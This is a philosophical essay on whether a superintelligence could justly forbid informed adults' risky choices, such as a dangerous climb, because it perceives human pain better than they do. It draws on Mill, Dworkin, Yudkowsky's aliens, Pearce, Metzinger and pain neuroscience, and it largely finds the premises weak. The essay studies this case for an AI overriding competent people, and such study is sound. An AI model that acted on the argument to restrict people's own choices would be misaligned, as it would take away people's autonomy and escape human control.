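# Could a superintelligence justly limit human freedom because humans do not understand suffering?

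## What is the argument, and where does it come from?

Paternalism is interference with a person's choices for that person's own good, without that person's consent. Adults do this to small children every day, and few people object, since a small child does not grasp what a bad burn or a fall from a window would be like. Philosophers have long argued about whether anyone may treat a competent adult the same way. The argument here extends that dispute to a superintelligence, a mind that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every domain. If such a mind could perceive human pain directly, and found in it something that humans fail to understand, then perhaps it would be in roughly the same position toward adults as adults are toward small children, and could justly limit what they do.

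Suppose a competent adult wants to make a climb that carries a 1 in 200 risk of years of severe nerve pain. She knows the risk and accepts it, nobody has pressured her, and she is the one who would suffer if it went wrong. A superintelligence agrees with her about the odds but forbids the climb, on the grounds that it understands what those years of pain would be like and no human does.

The case for the ban has four premises:

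1. Perception: the superintelligence perceives human pain directly.
2. Ignorance: human adults do not understand suffering, and explanation does not cure this.
3. Competence: people who do not understand suffering are unfit to make choices that risk it.
4. Authority: when people are unfit to choose about suffering, a mind that does understand it may choose for them.

It follows that the superintelligence may stop the climber, and may stop other adults from taking similar risks.

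Perception and ignorance are claims about minds, so evidence about minds could count for or against them, but such evidence alone could not settle competence and authority, which are moral claims. The comparison with children is meant to support the moral claims. It is a familiar case in which someone who fails to understand a harm loses the right to decide, and a person who understands it better decides instead.

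Each premise can fail while the others hold. The superintelligence might feel the climber's pain exactly as she does, but she might also understand it perfectly well. Humans might be very bad judges of suffering, and the superintelligence might be no better. Some ignorance also seems compatible with competence, since a woman pregnant for the first time has never felt labour, yet hardly anyone thinks her unfit to decide how to give birth. Even if the climber were unfit to decide, it would take a further argument to show that the superintelligence should decide for her, rather than her sister or a court.

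### The climber and the damaged bridge

The ban on the climb is paternalism by the usual test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* gives three conditions: one party interferes with another's liberty or autonomy, without the other's consent, and only because it believes the other will be better off. Autonomy is a person's ability and standing to run their own life by their own judgement, and the ban limits the climber's autonomy.

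Soft paternalism overrides only choices that are uninformed or not voluntary, while hard paternalism also overrides informed, voluntary ones. In John Stuart Mill's stock illustration, a man is about to walk onto a damaged bridge, and no one can warn him because he speaks only Japanese. A soft paternalist would hold him back only until it was clear whether he knew about the damage. If he knows and still wants to cross, the soft paternalist must let him, but a hard paternalist may still stop him. Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, describes the soft view in terms of voluntariness alone, as permitting interference only with actions that the person did not choose in a substantially voluntary way. That leaves open the important question of how much ignorance makes a choice less than voluntary.

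The climber seems to be like the man who knows the bridge is unsafe, but the ignorance premise implies that she is more like the man who doesn't. According to the premise, she knows the number but does not understand the suffering it refers to. If so, even a soft paternalist could hold her back, and the superintelligence would not need to defend hard paternalism. Without the premise, it would be practising ordinary hard paternalism, though with unusually good information. The appeal to soft paternalism seems to merit more attention than the science-fiction setting, because many liberals already accept soft paternalism.

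The argument also requires the climber to be wrong about a fact, namely what nerve pain is. The encyclopedia separates mistakes about facts from mistakes about values. A man who jumps out of a window because he believes he will float to the ground is wrong about a fact. If he jumps because he thinks it important to be spontaneous, he has, at worst, the wrong values, and a paternalist who corrects only factual errors must leave him alone. Likewise, if the superintelligence merely gives pain more weight and summits less weight than the climber does, it disagrees with her about how to live, and her ignorance is irrelevant.

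People can know a statistic without taking it in. In his 1971 essay *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin admits that he neglects his seat belt even though he knows the statistics, and he explains the habit as a failure to appreciate the risks "in an emotionally genuine manner". He thinks rational people might agree to give the state some power over dangers of this sort, if they are severe enough. But he names mountain-climbing among the activities that this power should not cover. People are entitled to take some risks, even very great ones. Having to fasten a belt is almost no burden to a driver, whereas a ban on climbing shuts people out of something that may be central to their idea of who they are. Climbing is therefore a hard case even for someone who accepts a fair amount of paternalism.

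Competence is the level of understanding and reasoning at which others must respect a person's decision. A person can reach it without being the best-informed party. An epistemic asymmetry is a lasting difference in what two parties know or can understand. It has to be lasting because if the superintelligence could explain nerve pain to the climber, the asymmetry would disappear, and so would the reason for the ban.

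The perception premise challenges part of Mill's defence of liberty. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argues that a person's own good is never a sufficient reason to compel them, partly because even the most ordinary man or woman has means of knowing their own feelings and circumstances that far exceed anyone else's. That claim about knowledge might be false if a mind could perceive pain directly. But Dworkin finds a second argument in Mill, that being able to choose is good in itself, however unwise the choice, and this argument does not depend on who knows most.

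### The aliens who felt human pain

Eliezer Yudkowsky's novella *Three Worlds Collide* (2009) is the closest thing to a dramatisation of the argument. Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and artificial intelligence, says he wrote it to illustrate some points about naturalistic metaethics, which tries to explain what moral judgements are without appealing to anything outside the natural world. In the story, a human starship meets an alien ship whose species eats most of its own children. The children are conscious and protest as they are eaten. While the humans are still arguing about whether to intervene, a third ship arrives, carrying beings who come to be known as the Super Happy People.

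These are aliens, not an AI. AI never worked in the story's world, so the reader has to apply any lesson about machines by analogy, but the resemblance is close enough to be useful. The human crew estimate that the newcomers think fifteen to thirty times as fast as people do. The aliens share thoughts during sex, and they can generally feel what others feel, including pain, which they never thought to exclude. Learning about the eaten children disables most of their crew. Three sisters take command, and one of them, the Lady 3rd Kiritsugu, speaks to the humans.

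She explains that her people did away with bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic conflict once they had the technology. Humans have not, so her people experience human existence as pain, and she asks humanity to remedy this. She cannot tell whether humans left things as they are by mistake, because they did not think it through, or because they really do want something different. Akon, the human commander, answers, "But we chose this; this is what we want." She replies, "That matters less to our values than to yours," and then raises the case of human children, who hold no theories about the meaning of pain.

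The four premises fit this exchange badly. Her suspicion that humans did not think it through comes near the ignorance premise, but she does not press it when Akon objects. She does not tell him that he is incompetent, or that he would agree with her if he could feel what she feels. She does not dispute that humans chose, but she gives the choice less weight than he does. They disagree about values, and would still disagree if humans understood their suffering completely.

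The aliens may also not be paternalists in the strict sense, which requires acting *only* for the other party's good. Human pain hurts them, so they have their own stake in ending it. But Kiritsugu adds that if they ever met a species that circumstances did not allow them to repair, they would alter their own empathy, replacing the shared pain with an urge to relieve the pain of others. They could then still want to help without feeling anyone's pain, so their reasoning may depend less on direct perception than it first appears.

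They also don't perceive as well as one might expect. Their automatic greeting to the humans treats childbirth as a pleasure to be drawn out, because it is their own greatest pleasure. They are astonished to learn that it hurts humans, and they apologise. At that point, at least, they were assuming that humans felt the same way they did.

Kiritsugu does state the authority premise in the story, but she applies it to the human ship's Confessor, an officer whose task is to guard the crew's sanity. She asks whether he is the true decision-maker, and when he says no, she tells him that he should take control if he has superior competence. He refuses, saying that Confessors swear to stay out of leadership and that he is too old. He later tells Akon that people who remember as much disaster as he does are too cautious to lead. Yudkowsky thus has one character state the premise and another, arguably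 the wisest human on board, flatly reject it.

The aliens' final proposal goes well beyond limiting freedom. They would change human nature to remove bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic trouble. In return, they would change themselves to acquire a sense of humour and a taste for more complicated pleasures. To compensate the child-eating species, which they also mean to reform, both humans and aliens would adopt a version of its custom, eating infants who are not yet conscious. The offer is strangely fair-minded, but one of the crew points out that humans cannot decline it.

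### Who supplies which premise

David Pearce's non-fiction work *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012) adds another part of the argument. It describes a superintelligence that can take up every first-person perspective and therefore understands a person's feelings better than the person does. Pearce expects such minds to descend from biologically enhanced humans, and he doubts that digital computers can feel anything.

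In *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, Thomas Metzinger (2017) imagines a benevolent machine that people accept as a moral authority and that knows more about their suffering than they could ever discover themselves. The machine concludes that non-existence would be best for all future conscious beings. Metzinger offers this scenario as a tool for thinking, not as a prediction.

Pearce supplies the perception premise in its strongest form. Pearce also offers a kind of ignorance premise, calling the human failure to grasp other points of view "an epistemic limitation". But that is ignorance of other people's feelings, and the climber risks her own pain. Pearce also compares present-day humans to small children, to suggest that humanity might grow up into something better. That is different from saying that someone should restrict human freedom until then.

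Metzinger's machine works from an enormous body of data about behaviour and about how evolved minds deceive themselves. It need not feel human pain, so the perception premise is missing, or at least replaced by inference. The ignorance premise is much stronger than Pearce's because it covers people's knowledge of their own lives. Metzinger also comes close to the competence premise, since the machine concludes that human beings cannot act in their own best interest. On authority, people in the scenario already defer to the machine on moral questions, but Metzinger does not settle whether deferring to its judgement would oblige them to obey it.

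Yudkowsky's aliens supply a flawed example of perception, a suspicion that humans are ignorant, and a blunt statement of authority. The whole argument goes from the perception of pain to the incompetence of adults, and from there to a right to forbid. None of the three works contains all of it. The parts fit together well enough to be worth testing as one argument, but Pearce, Metzinger and Yudkowsky should not be held responsible for a conclusion that none of them drew in this form.

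### Advising, restricting and altering

Suppose the superintelligence does understand nerve pain better than the climber. It could advise her, restrict her, or alter her, and a reason for one of these may not be a reason for another.

Advice would mean telling her what those years would be like, as vividly as she is willing to hear it, and then leaving the choice to her. This is the most natural response to ignorance. Dworkin says of smokers that where people do not know the facts, the remedy is education and warnings. The ignorance premise in the argument for a ban must therefore include the claim that teaching will not work. The line between advice and other kinds of influence is also unclear. According to the encyclopedia, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein counts warnings as "nudges", meaning ways of steering people without forbidding them anything. He also counts subliminal messages that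 urge people to eat healthy food, though a subliminal message to the climber about nerve pain would not exactly be advice.

Restriction would mean closing the route to her. She would go home wanting the same things as before, and she could complain, appeal, or try to persuade the superintelligence that it had misjudged her. The four premises are meant to support this kind of restriction.

Altering her could mean removing her wish to climb, or changing her nerves so that the injury would not hurt. With her agreement, the change to her nerves might make her freer, since she could climb without risking the pain. Without her agreement, either change interferes with her life more than a ban does. It also makes her later contentment poor evidence that the change was right, because the change itself may have produced that contentment. In one of the story's endings, Akon waits for the aliens' ships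 and foresees that the survivors will come to regret not having eaten the bodies of dead infants. Their regret will be sincere, but it will not show that the aliens were right.

The three works have surprisingly little to do with restricting freedom. Yudkowsky's aliens want to alter humans. Pearce speculates that a superintelligence might also alter people, rebuilding a person as a "blissful smart angel". Metzinger's machine, in the essay's closing questions, tries to convince people. The University of Cambridge's *Living with artificial intelligence* does discuss a loss of freedom, suggesting that machines with better morals than ours might stop people from favouring their own tribes. But it compares this to losing the freedom to keep slaves or to put children to work in factories. Those are freedoms to harm others, whereas a ban on the climb has to be justified by the climber's own good.

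## Could another mind perceive a person's pain directly?

Saying that a superintelligence perceives human pain directly could mean that it reads the pain from the person's brain, that it has a matching pain of its own, or that it shares the same single experience with the person. A mind that shared the experience would have the person's pain itself, whereas one that only read brains might know exactly how much someone hurts without hurting at all. There are real cases of each kind, though none comes close to a superintelligence.

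### Reading pain off the brain

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen that accompany brain activity. In *An fMRI-Based Neurologic Signature of Physical Pain*, Wager, Atlas and colleagues (2013) scanned 114 healthy volunteers in four studies while applying heat to their forearms. In the first study, they trained a statistical model to predict from the scans how much pain people reported, which produced a pattern spread over many brain regions. In the second study, which tested the pattern on new people, it correctly identified 93% of the painful cases and 93% of the painless ones. In another, a strong opioid weakened the pattern. The researchers also recruited people who still felt intensely rejected after a break-up and showed them photographs of their former partners. Given one scan of a person feeling painful heat and another of the same person viewing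 the photograph, the pattern identified the painful heat 95% of the time. *Common and distinct neural representations of aversive somatic and visceral stimulation* reports somewhat lower accuracy in a later test across 18 studies, where the pattern correctly identified 73% of painful cases and 92% of painless ones.

Comparing two scans of one person doesn't require different people to use the rating scale in the same way. Comparing different people is much harder. Hoeppli, Nahman-Averbuch and colleagues (2022), in *Dissociation between individual differences in self-reported pain intensity and underlying fMRI brain activation*, gave 101 people the same heat, 48°C, and got ratings from 0.07 to 10 on a ten-point scale. Everyone showed the 2013 pattern, but how strongly they showed it was unrelated to their pain ratings (the correlation was 0.002). The people who gave low ratings also needed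 a larger rise in temperature before they reported any change, which suggests that they really did feel less, rather than just using the scale differently.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025) did find a link in *A Replicable and Generalizable Neuroimaging‐Based Indicator of Pain Sensitivity Across Individuals*, which used many more people: 1,046 across six datasets from China, the United States and South Korea. People's average ratings of laser pulses of the same energy ranged from 0.8 to 9.9, and the model explained about 24% of the differences between people whose data had not been used to build it. Adding questionnaires and sensory tests raised that to about 36%. The model also worked in patients with nerve pain after shingles, though it predicted their ratings of the laser pulses rather than their ongoing pain.

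The climber risks long-lasting nerve pain, and the closest work on it uses electrodes inside the brain. In *Human intracranial signal stability tracks anatomical accuracy after electrode reimplantation*, Leriche, Wozny and colleagues (2026) studied five people whose nerve pain had resisted treatment. Surgeons removed one set of electrodes and implanted another some weeks later. At all 17 brain sites, the main rhythm stayed within one cycle per second of its earlier frequency. The same group had already predicted day-to-day changes in chronic pain from similar recordings. So a machine could plausibly follow one person's pain for months, once it had learned that person's signals.

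A superintelligence would presumably do much better than this, so the limits of present scanners are a weak objection to it. Even simple averaging helps. In *Quantifying cerebral contributions to pain beyond nociception*, two brain patterns together explained about 26% of the variation in single pain ratings, but 89% when the researchers averaged over 25 trials.

The more lasting difficulty is that researchers train such models on what people say about their pain, and count a scan as a good measure if it agrees with those reports. Doctors might reasonably trust a model trained on a million reports over one odd report, for instance from someone faking an injury, or use it for a patient who cannot speak. But it would be hard to use the model to show that people *in general* misjudge their pain, because it learned from their judgements. Switching to another standard, such as facial expression,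 would not obviously help, because someone would still have to decide which measure to believe when the two disagreed. *A distributed brain response predicting the facial expression of acute nociceptive pain* reports that the existing brain signatures could not predict the faces people made while in pain.

Reading a person's pain also seems not enough to support the argument, which assumes that the superintelligence would find something in pain that humans miss. A pain score of nine out of ten is no more vivid than odds of 1 in 200.

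### Having a matching pain

Pearce models direct perception of another's pain on mirror-touch synaesthesia, a condition in which people feel touch on their own bodies when they see someone touch another person. He says a person with this condition who sees you cut yourself is liable to feel a stab of pain as acutely as you do. In his account, a vastly extended version of this sense would let a "full-spectrum" superintelligence, which masters the subjective as well as the formal side of minds, understand people better than they understand themselves.

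The condition is an extreme form of an ordinary response. Banissy and Ward (2013) explain in *Mechanisms of self-other representations and vicarious experiences of touch in mirror-touch synesthesia* that watching someone in pain activates brain regions that also take part in feeling pain, but most observers feel no pain themselves. *Why vicarious experience is not an instance of synesthesia* cites estimates that about 1.6% of people feel mirrored touch and about 30% feel mirrored pain. These figures may depend on who is asked. In *Vicarious experiences of touch (mirror touch) in a Chinese sample*, Li, Hao and colleagues (2022) got more reports of mirrored touch from 298 Chinese participants than earlier researchers had from Western ones.

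Probably none of these people perceives another person's pain, because the feeling is set off by the sight of the touch or injury. Goldstick (2023), in *Can a Thought's Whole Subject-Matter Be Itself?*, quotes the anaesthetist Henry Beecher on American soldiers wounded at Anzio in the Second World War. Many had extensive wounds but denied being in pain, or had so little that they wanted no medication. A mirror-touch synaesthete who saw them would presumably have winced at wounds that did not hurt the man who had them. *Visual perspective and body ownership modulate vicarious pain and touch* describes the two main explanations of the condition, which are that the observer's touch regions are overactive and that the observer has trouble telling self from other. Neither explanation requires any signal from the sufferer's nerves.

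Pearce could reply that his superintelligence would be linked to the sufferer's brain and would not need to look at wounds. He does suggest that mutual brain scanning could provide "a kind of naturalised telepathy". If the link worked perfectly, the superintelligence would feel exactly what the sufferer feels and know as much as she does about how this pain feels. It's hard to see how it could know her pain better than she does, unless it did something more with the pain afterwards, such as comparing it with millions of others. That would be an advantage in understanding, not in perception.

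Pearce also expects such a mind to be kind, since no one who feels another's pain as their own would wantonly hurt them. The evidence from humans is mixed. Some researchers have linked mirrored pain and touch to higher self-rated empathy, but *Mirror-Touch Synaesthesia Is Not Associated with Heightened Empathy* reports evidence against this link.

G Gordon Worley III raises a more basic doubt in a comment on Pearce's *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, an excerpt from the same essay on the website Qualia Computing. Worley objects that humans model other people with the same machinery they use to model themselves, and that a superintelligence may not work this way. The reply is that a mind which cannot understand every point of view does not count as full-spectrum. This defends Pearce's claim by definition, but leaves open whether any actual superintelligence would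 meet that definition.

Pearce himself thinks some would not. A machine without feeling could represent the formal properties of a mind, but he holds that it "can't know or care" what it does to the beings it affects. It might model nerve pain flawlessly, including every word a patient would say, without knowing what the words were about.

If he is right, the climber knows more about what pain is like than the machine does. She has had toothache, and has perhaps broken a wrist. She may not know what nerve pain is like, but she has phenomenal knowledge of pain, which means she knows from experience what it is like. The machine has no such knowledge, so in the comparison with children, it is in the position of the child who has never touched a hot stove. It might still predict better than anyone how much she would regret the climb, and she might be wise to listen. But its case would then rest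 on prediction rather than on any perception of her pain.

### One headache or two?

Tatiana and Krista Hogan are Canadian twins, born in 2006 and joined at the head. A thin band of tissue appears to connect their brains at the thalamus, which relays signals from most of the senses and plays a part in pain. *Could Conjoined Twins Share a Mind?* (Dominus, 2011) describes an early video in which one baby has a blood test and the other starts to cry. In an unpublished test when the girls were two, their neurosurgeon covered Krista's eyes and flashed a strobe light in Tatiana's. Electrodes on Krista's scalp picked up a strong response from the part of the brain that assembles images.

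*A Case of Shared Consciousness* (Cochrane, 2020) relies mostly on documentaries and newspaper articles, because no peer-reviewed report on the twins, Krista and Tatiana, existed. In one scene, Krista says that her sister has a headache, and then both girls howl at the same moment. When an interviewer asks which of them gets the headache, Tatiana answers that both do. In another scene, they fall while sledging, and Tatiana lands on her buttock. Krista later says that she felt it but that it didn't hurt her, although she had cried because her sister was hurt. This evidence is thin, and the anecdotes conflict. In Dominus's article, Krista likes ketchup and Tatiana does not, while Cochrane reports the reverse.

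Cochrane argues that nothing the twins say or do could settle whether they had one headache between them or two that matched, and that no practical brain scan could either. In principle, a scientist could try to change how the headache feels to one girl without changing how it feels to the other. If that worked, there would be two headaches. But nobody has fine enough control over the brain to try it.

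Cochrane still thinks it likely that the twins share some experiences, because the brain seems to make each aspect of an experience conscious where it processes that aspect, without copying it elsewhere. When Krista hurts her arm, her brain does the early processing before any signal reaches Tatiana, so both girls would share the same piece of conscious experience. But on some theories of consciousness, an experience becomes conscious only through later or much wider brain activity. If so, the twins may share the early, unconscious processing and each have a separate pain. Cochrane replies that what makes an experience conscious is a separate question from where its content is located. That seems right, but it does not show that the content is local.

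The sledging accident is more relevant to the ban on the climb than the headache is, because Krista apparently had the sensation without the hurt. Pain researchers distinguish the sensory side of pain, such as its location, from its affective side, its unpleasantness. The two can also occur separately in one person. Goldstick cites a 1948 report on ten dying patients who had lobotomies for intractable pain. Afterwards they said they noticed some pain when they thought about it but were indifferent to it.

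A superintelligence could therefore share the climber's sensation and still overestimate or underestimate how bad it was for her. It would also be in pain itself, so, like Yudkowsky's aliens, it would have its own reasons for keeping her off the mountain.

### Can people be wrong about being in pain?

If someone says that she is in pain, others normally believe her. The special weight that people give to what others say about their own experiences is called first-person authority. To correct her, a superintelligence would have to show why its judgment should outweigh her report, and how hard that is depends on where her authority comes from.

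One answer is that the sufferer is in the best position to know. Dretske, in *The Epistemology of Pain*, distinguishes feeling pain from knowing that one is in pain. Chickens feel pain, but they probably have no concept of it and so don't know that they are in it. Adults do have the concept. They are aware of any pain that really hurts, and people who understand what awareness is can generally tell when they are aware of something, so they know that they are in pain without looking for evidence. But people can be aware of something without noticing that it has changed. In Dretske's example, a woman sees six rocks on a shelf, looks away, and then sees seven without noticing the difference. Similarly, someone could perhaps feel a worse pain than yesterday's without noticing that it was worse.

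Hacker, in *Of Knowledge and of Knowing That Someone Is in Pain*, follows Ludwig Wittgenstein in rejecting the idea that sufferers observe their pain. Children learn to say "it hurts" as an extension of crying and groaning, and the words express pain much as a groan does. A speaker's word about her pain counts unless there is a particular reason to doubt it, but not because she is an expert on her pain, as a scholar might be on Renaissance painting. On this view, a superintelligence could not gain more authority than she has about her pain by knowing more, because her authority does not come from knowledge. Hacker concedes that Wittgenstein's conclusion has won little support.

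Goldstick goes further and argues that, in some ordinary senses of "pain", people cannot be wrong about whether they are in pain. To be in pain is partly to want a sensation to stop. People who believe they want something tend to act just as if they did, so the belief can itself be a kind of want. An immediate belief that one is in pain could then amount to being in pain. The argument is ingenious, but it isn't obvious that such a belief would hurt.

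Goldstick quotes several cases from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel that are awkward for this view. People confuse mild pains with itches, a football player sincerely denies that he is hurt, and some psychosomatic pains might be sincere beliefs in a pain that isn't there. Timothy Williamson argues that there are also borderline states in which a person cannot know whether what she feels is pain. Even the case of the soldiers at Anzio can be interpreted in two ways. Some theorists held that the soldiers had the sensation of pain and that joy at surviving blocked only their reaction to it. The psychologist Ronald Melzack and the neurologist K. L. Casey thought it more reasonable to say that the soldiers felt no pain.

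So people can probably be wrong about pain sometimes. But most of these cases involve pain that is faint, borderline or unnoticed, and Schwitzgebel grants that it is hard to go too badly wrong about really vivid pain. Years of severe nerve pain would be vivid, so the superintelligence would have the least room to correct people about the kind of pain it wants to protect the climber from.

### Whose scale is right?

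Suppose a man already has the nerve pain the climber is risking. He rates it four out of ten, and a superintelligence that feels it along with him rates it nine. He might be lying or trying to seem brave. He might also have once had kidney stones, and rate most pain low by comparison.

The superintelligence could support its rating of nine by pointing out that he wakes every night and would give up his savings for a week without the pain. That would be a fair way to correct him, but it relies on his own responses, and an observer who felt nothing could do the same. If everything else about him also fits a rating of four, it is unclear what would make nine correct.

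Anyone can calibrate two thermometers against melting ice, but there is no agreed reference point for comparing two minds' pain. Hoeppli and colleagues found that people's ratings of the same heat covered almost the whole pain scale, even though human nervous systems are much alike. A mind built differently could differ from all of them even more. Wager and colleagues could avoid this problem by comparing each person only with themselves, but a superintelligence comparing its own pain with a human's cannot.

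A mind that never otherwise hurts might find his pain overwhelming, much as news of the eaten children overwhelmed Yudkowsky's aliens. It could sincerely call a pain he rates as four unbearable, but it would be describing its own experience, not his. A mind that hurt for billions of people at once would be in a state no human has ever been in. The total might be dreadful, but each person bears only their own share, so only the climber's share can justify a ban for her own good. A mind might also grow so used to pain that it hardly noticed hers.

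The man may be the one who is rating his pain wrongly, since he has lived with it for years and a fresh mind might notice what he no longer does. But getting used to a pain can mean that it hurts less or that he complains about it less. If it hurts less, his four is correct, and the superintelligence is feeling something that he isn't. If he only complains less, his sleep and his choices should still show how much it hurts. Either way, the superintelligence would have to adjust its own pain until it matched his, and it could not then use the adjusted pain as independent evidence that he was wrong.

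The climber's own case is harder still because she has no nerve pain yet for a superintelligence to perceive. It can perceive the pain of people who have had the injury and predict that hers would be similar. But Zhang and colleagues' volunteers rated the pain of the same laser pulse very differently, and brain scans explained only a small part of the variation. A superintelligence could no doubt narrow that range considerably, and people may be poor judges of pains they have yet to feel. Even then, it would be predicting her pain, as she is, though with far better data.

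## What does it take to understand suffering?

Suppose the superintelligence predicts the climber's pain perfectly. It could tell her what it predicts, and she might understand it. According to the ignorance premise, she would not. But "understanding suffering" can mean at least five things, and people often have one without another:

1. Knowing what it is like. Someone who has had nerve pain knows how it feels, even if she has no idea why it started.
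2. Knowing its causes. A neurologist may know these in detail without ever having had the pain.
3. Knowing how much of it there is. This includes how strong it is, how long it lasts and how many people have it.
4. Knowing how bad it is. Two patients can agree that an operation means a month of moderate pain and disagree about whether that is worse than a limp.
5. Giving it due weight in action. A man may know exactly how bad his toothaches are and still put off seeing the dentist.

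The claim that explanation cannot convey an understanding of suffering is clearly wrong about the causes of pain, which medical schools teach every year. It is only slightly more plausible about how much suffering there is. It is far more plausible about what suffering is like, because a well-known argument in the philosophy of mind suggests that no explanation could supply that knowledge.

### Mary burns her hand

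In his 1982 knowledge argument, Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and has learned every physical fact about colour vision. It seems obvious that she learns something when she leaves the room and sees something red, so Jackson concluded that there are facts beyond the physical ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* cites a survey in which 82% of people agreed that Mary would not know what it is like to see red while still in the room.

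Mørch, in *Phenomenal Knowledge Why*, retells the story with pain in place of color. This Mary knows everything about the physiology of pain but was born unable to feel it, which is a real medical condition. She finds a cure, takes it, and burns her hand. Before the burn, she could presumably use the word "pain" correctly and identify people in pain from their brain scans. But she lacked what philosophers call a phenomenal concept, a way of thinking about pain in terms of how it feels.

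Many philosophers reject Jackson's conclusion about physical facts, often because they think Mary comes to know an old fact in a new way. The ignorance premise can still be true if they are right, because it needs only the more modest claim that some knowledge of pain comes from feeling it. On this reading, the premise is that human adults lack a concept of suffering, or of some kinds of suffering, and that words cannot give it to them.

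Having the concept may still not be enough. The encyclopedia describes Marianna, who leaves her black-and-white surroundings for rooms full of randomly coloured objects. She now knows what it is like to see blue, but she hasn't seen the sky and may wrongly guess that it looks red to other people. Similarly, the climber may have felt something very like nerve pain when she hit her elbow, without knowing that the two are alike. Telling her would remove at least this part of her ignorance.

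### What a first pain teaches

Kahane (2009), in *Feeling pain for the very first time*, argues that such a person also gains normative knowledge, meaning knowledge about what is good or bad or what there is reason to do. In Mørch's summary, she learns why pain is bad and why people should not inflict it on others. Kahane argues that internalism cannot explain what she has learned. Internalism is roughly the view that a person's reasons depend on what they already want or would want after thinking it over.

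This version of the argument helps the superintelligence most. If Kahane is right, there may be facts about value that people can learn only by suffering, and a mind that had suffered more might know more of them. The superintelligence could also argue that nerve pain would give the climber a reason to avoid it, whatever she wanted.

One reply draws on David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow, who hold that Mary gains only abilities, such as recognising, remembering and imagining the experience, and learns no new fact. Mørch points out that critics could extend this to value. On their view, Mary would become able to condemn pain, or to express her hatred of it, in a way she could not before, but she would not discover that it is bad. This would undermine the superintelligence's appeal to soft paternalism, which depends on the climber being wrong about a fact. The climber might still lack an ability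 that good decisions require, but the superintelligence would have to show that separately.

Mørch thinks Mary learns why people do try to avoid pain, whether or not she learns that they should. In another of Mørch's examples, Maya, who has never felt pain and doesn't know that people avoid it, steps on a nail. Mørch argues that from this one experience Maya can predict that she and everyone else will try to avoid the feeling unless they have some further reason not to. Mørch limits the claim to pain that is unpleasant in the normal way, since people with a disorder called pain asymbolia report pains they have no inclination to avoid. If Mørch is right, feeling nerve pain would show the climber why people try to avoid it. But the prediction doesn't imply that the climber will try to avoid it, because wanting to reach the summit gives her a further reason not to.

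In *Metaethical Experientialism*, the philosopher Andrew Lee argues that anyone who knows what extreme pain is like is in a position to know that it is bad. He suggests that readers who doubt this press a hand against a hot skillet for several seconds and then reconsider. On his view, knowing what an experience is like also puts a person in a position to know roughly how bad it is.

Lee's claim gives the superintelligence less support than it may seem to, because he means only that pain is bad as far as it goes. Pain could still be worth having for the sake of something else, and Lee leaves open whether its badness gives anyone a reason to prevent it. Some philosophers go further and claim that because people know the badness of pain so directly, pleasure and pain are the only things that matter. Joe Carlsmith thinks this is a bad argument, since direct acquaintance with pain, if it exists,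 is just another way of detecting a natural thing. Lee does not rely on this argument, and his view allows friendship and knowledge to be good in themselves.

In any case, the climber has had toothache and hated it, so she already has whatever Mary gained from the burn, including any knowledge that pain is bad. The same is true of almost every adult. These arguments therefore show at most that people are ignorant of extreme kinds of pain they have never had, and of the pain of others.

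### Is indifference a kind of ignorance?

In *Knowledge by Acquaintance & Impartial Virtue*, Atiq argues that people who don't care about the suffering of others lack acquaintance with it. Acquaintance is Bertrand Russell's term for knowing a thing by being directly aware of it, as a person with a headache knows the headache, which is different from knowing truths about it. By "suffering" Atiq means pain together with a felt aversion to it, and he argues that anyone acquainted with another person's suffering would necessarily want to relieve it.

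Philosophers sometimes imagine a Caligula who understands exactly how his victims feel and enjoys their suffering more because of it. Atiq's account implies that his understanding must be incomplete. This makes sense of the common feeling that cruel people fail to see what they are doing, but a sceptic could answer that Caligula knows everything there is to know and simply has different desires.

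Atiq holds that nobody can be directly acquainted with another person's suffering. Empathic distress only approximates such acquaintance, and people who respond to that distress by helping, when they could look away, show a kind of intellectual courage. A superintelligence that directly shared people's pain would do what Atiq thinks impossible. If the rest of his argument is right, it could not be indifferent to those people. That would be reassuring, but it would show only that the superintelligence cared about the climber, as her sister may too.

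The climber isn't indifferent to anyone, and the pain she risks is her own. Acquaintance also seems the wrong kind of knowledge to demand before a choice. Atiq quotes the philosopher Michael Tye, who thinks Mary may no longer know a shade of red a few moments after turning away from it. If pain works the same way, a patient stops understanding her pain as soon as it lifts. Only people currently in agony would understand agony, and they are seldom in a good state to make decisions. And no one, including the superintelligence, can be acquainted with the climber's nerve pain before it exists.

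### From toothache to nerve pain

A gap remains between the pains she has had and the one she is risking. *What Imagination Teaches* (Kind, 2018) describes a pessimistic view of such gaps. Lewis held that when an experience is new enough, having it is the best way, and perhaps the only way, to learn what it is like. L. A. Paul calls some experiences "epistemically transformative", meaning that people cannot learn what they are like beforehand from books or other people's testimony. How far this view applies to her depends largely on whether years of severe nerve pain are a new kind of experience or much more of a familiar one.

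An example from the philosopher Earl Conee, described in the encyclopedia, suggests how imagination might help. Martha has never seen cherry red, but she is very good at picturing a shade between two she has seen. When someone tells her that cherry red is midway between burgundy red and fire red, she can picture it. The climber's task is harder because she has to imagine a pain well beyond the worst she has had, rather than one between two she has felt. She can think of a toothache and imagine "more than this", but it's not clear that what she imagines is anything like the real pain.

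Some philosophers doubt that people can imagine pain. Radden (2021), in *Imagined and delusional pain*, argues that feelings of pain and suffering resist being imagined in one key way. In a similar dispute about memory, *The Heterogeneity of Pain Memory and Pain Amnesia* asks what counts as successfully remembering a pain, since a person might recall its location, intensity or quality without recalling the others. If people can neither imagine nor relive pain, someone who once had years of nerve pain is not much better off than the climber when she thinks about it now. But it would be odd to say that she doesn't know how bad it was, because she remembers that she could not sleep and would have done almost anything to make it stop.

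A person may judge how bad a pain is without imagining how it feels. In Hare and Gardiner's *Pain and evil*, R. M. Hare says that he cannot imagine what electric torture would be like, though he sees that somebody might inflict it on him. Presumably he could still tell that it was worth great effort to avoid.

This kind of knowledge also seems to come in degrees. Lee argues in *Knowing What It's Like* that it runs along a spectrum from approximate to exact, and Cath distinguishes gold, silver and bronze grades of it in *Transformative Experiences and the Equivocation Objection*. Someone who has only been told that nerve pain burns and doesn't let up would be near the bottom. People buy books such as *What It Is Like to Go to War*, apparently hoping to learn about experiences they have not had. Cath treats this in *Knowing What It Is Like and Testimony* as a puzzle for the view that testimony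 cannot teach such things. These readers probably do learn something, though less than a soldier knows.

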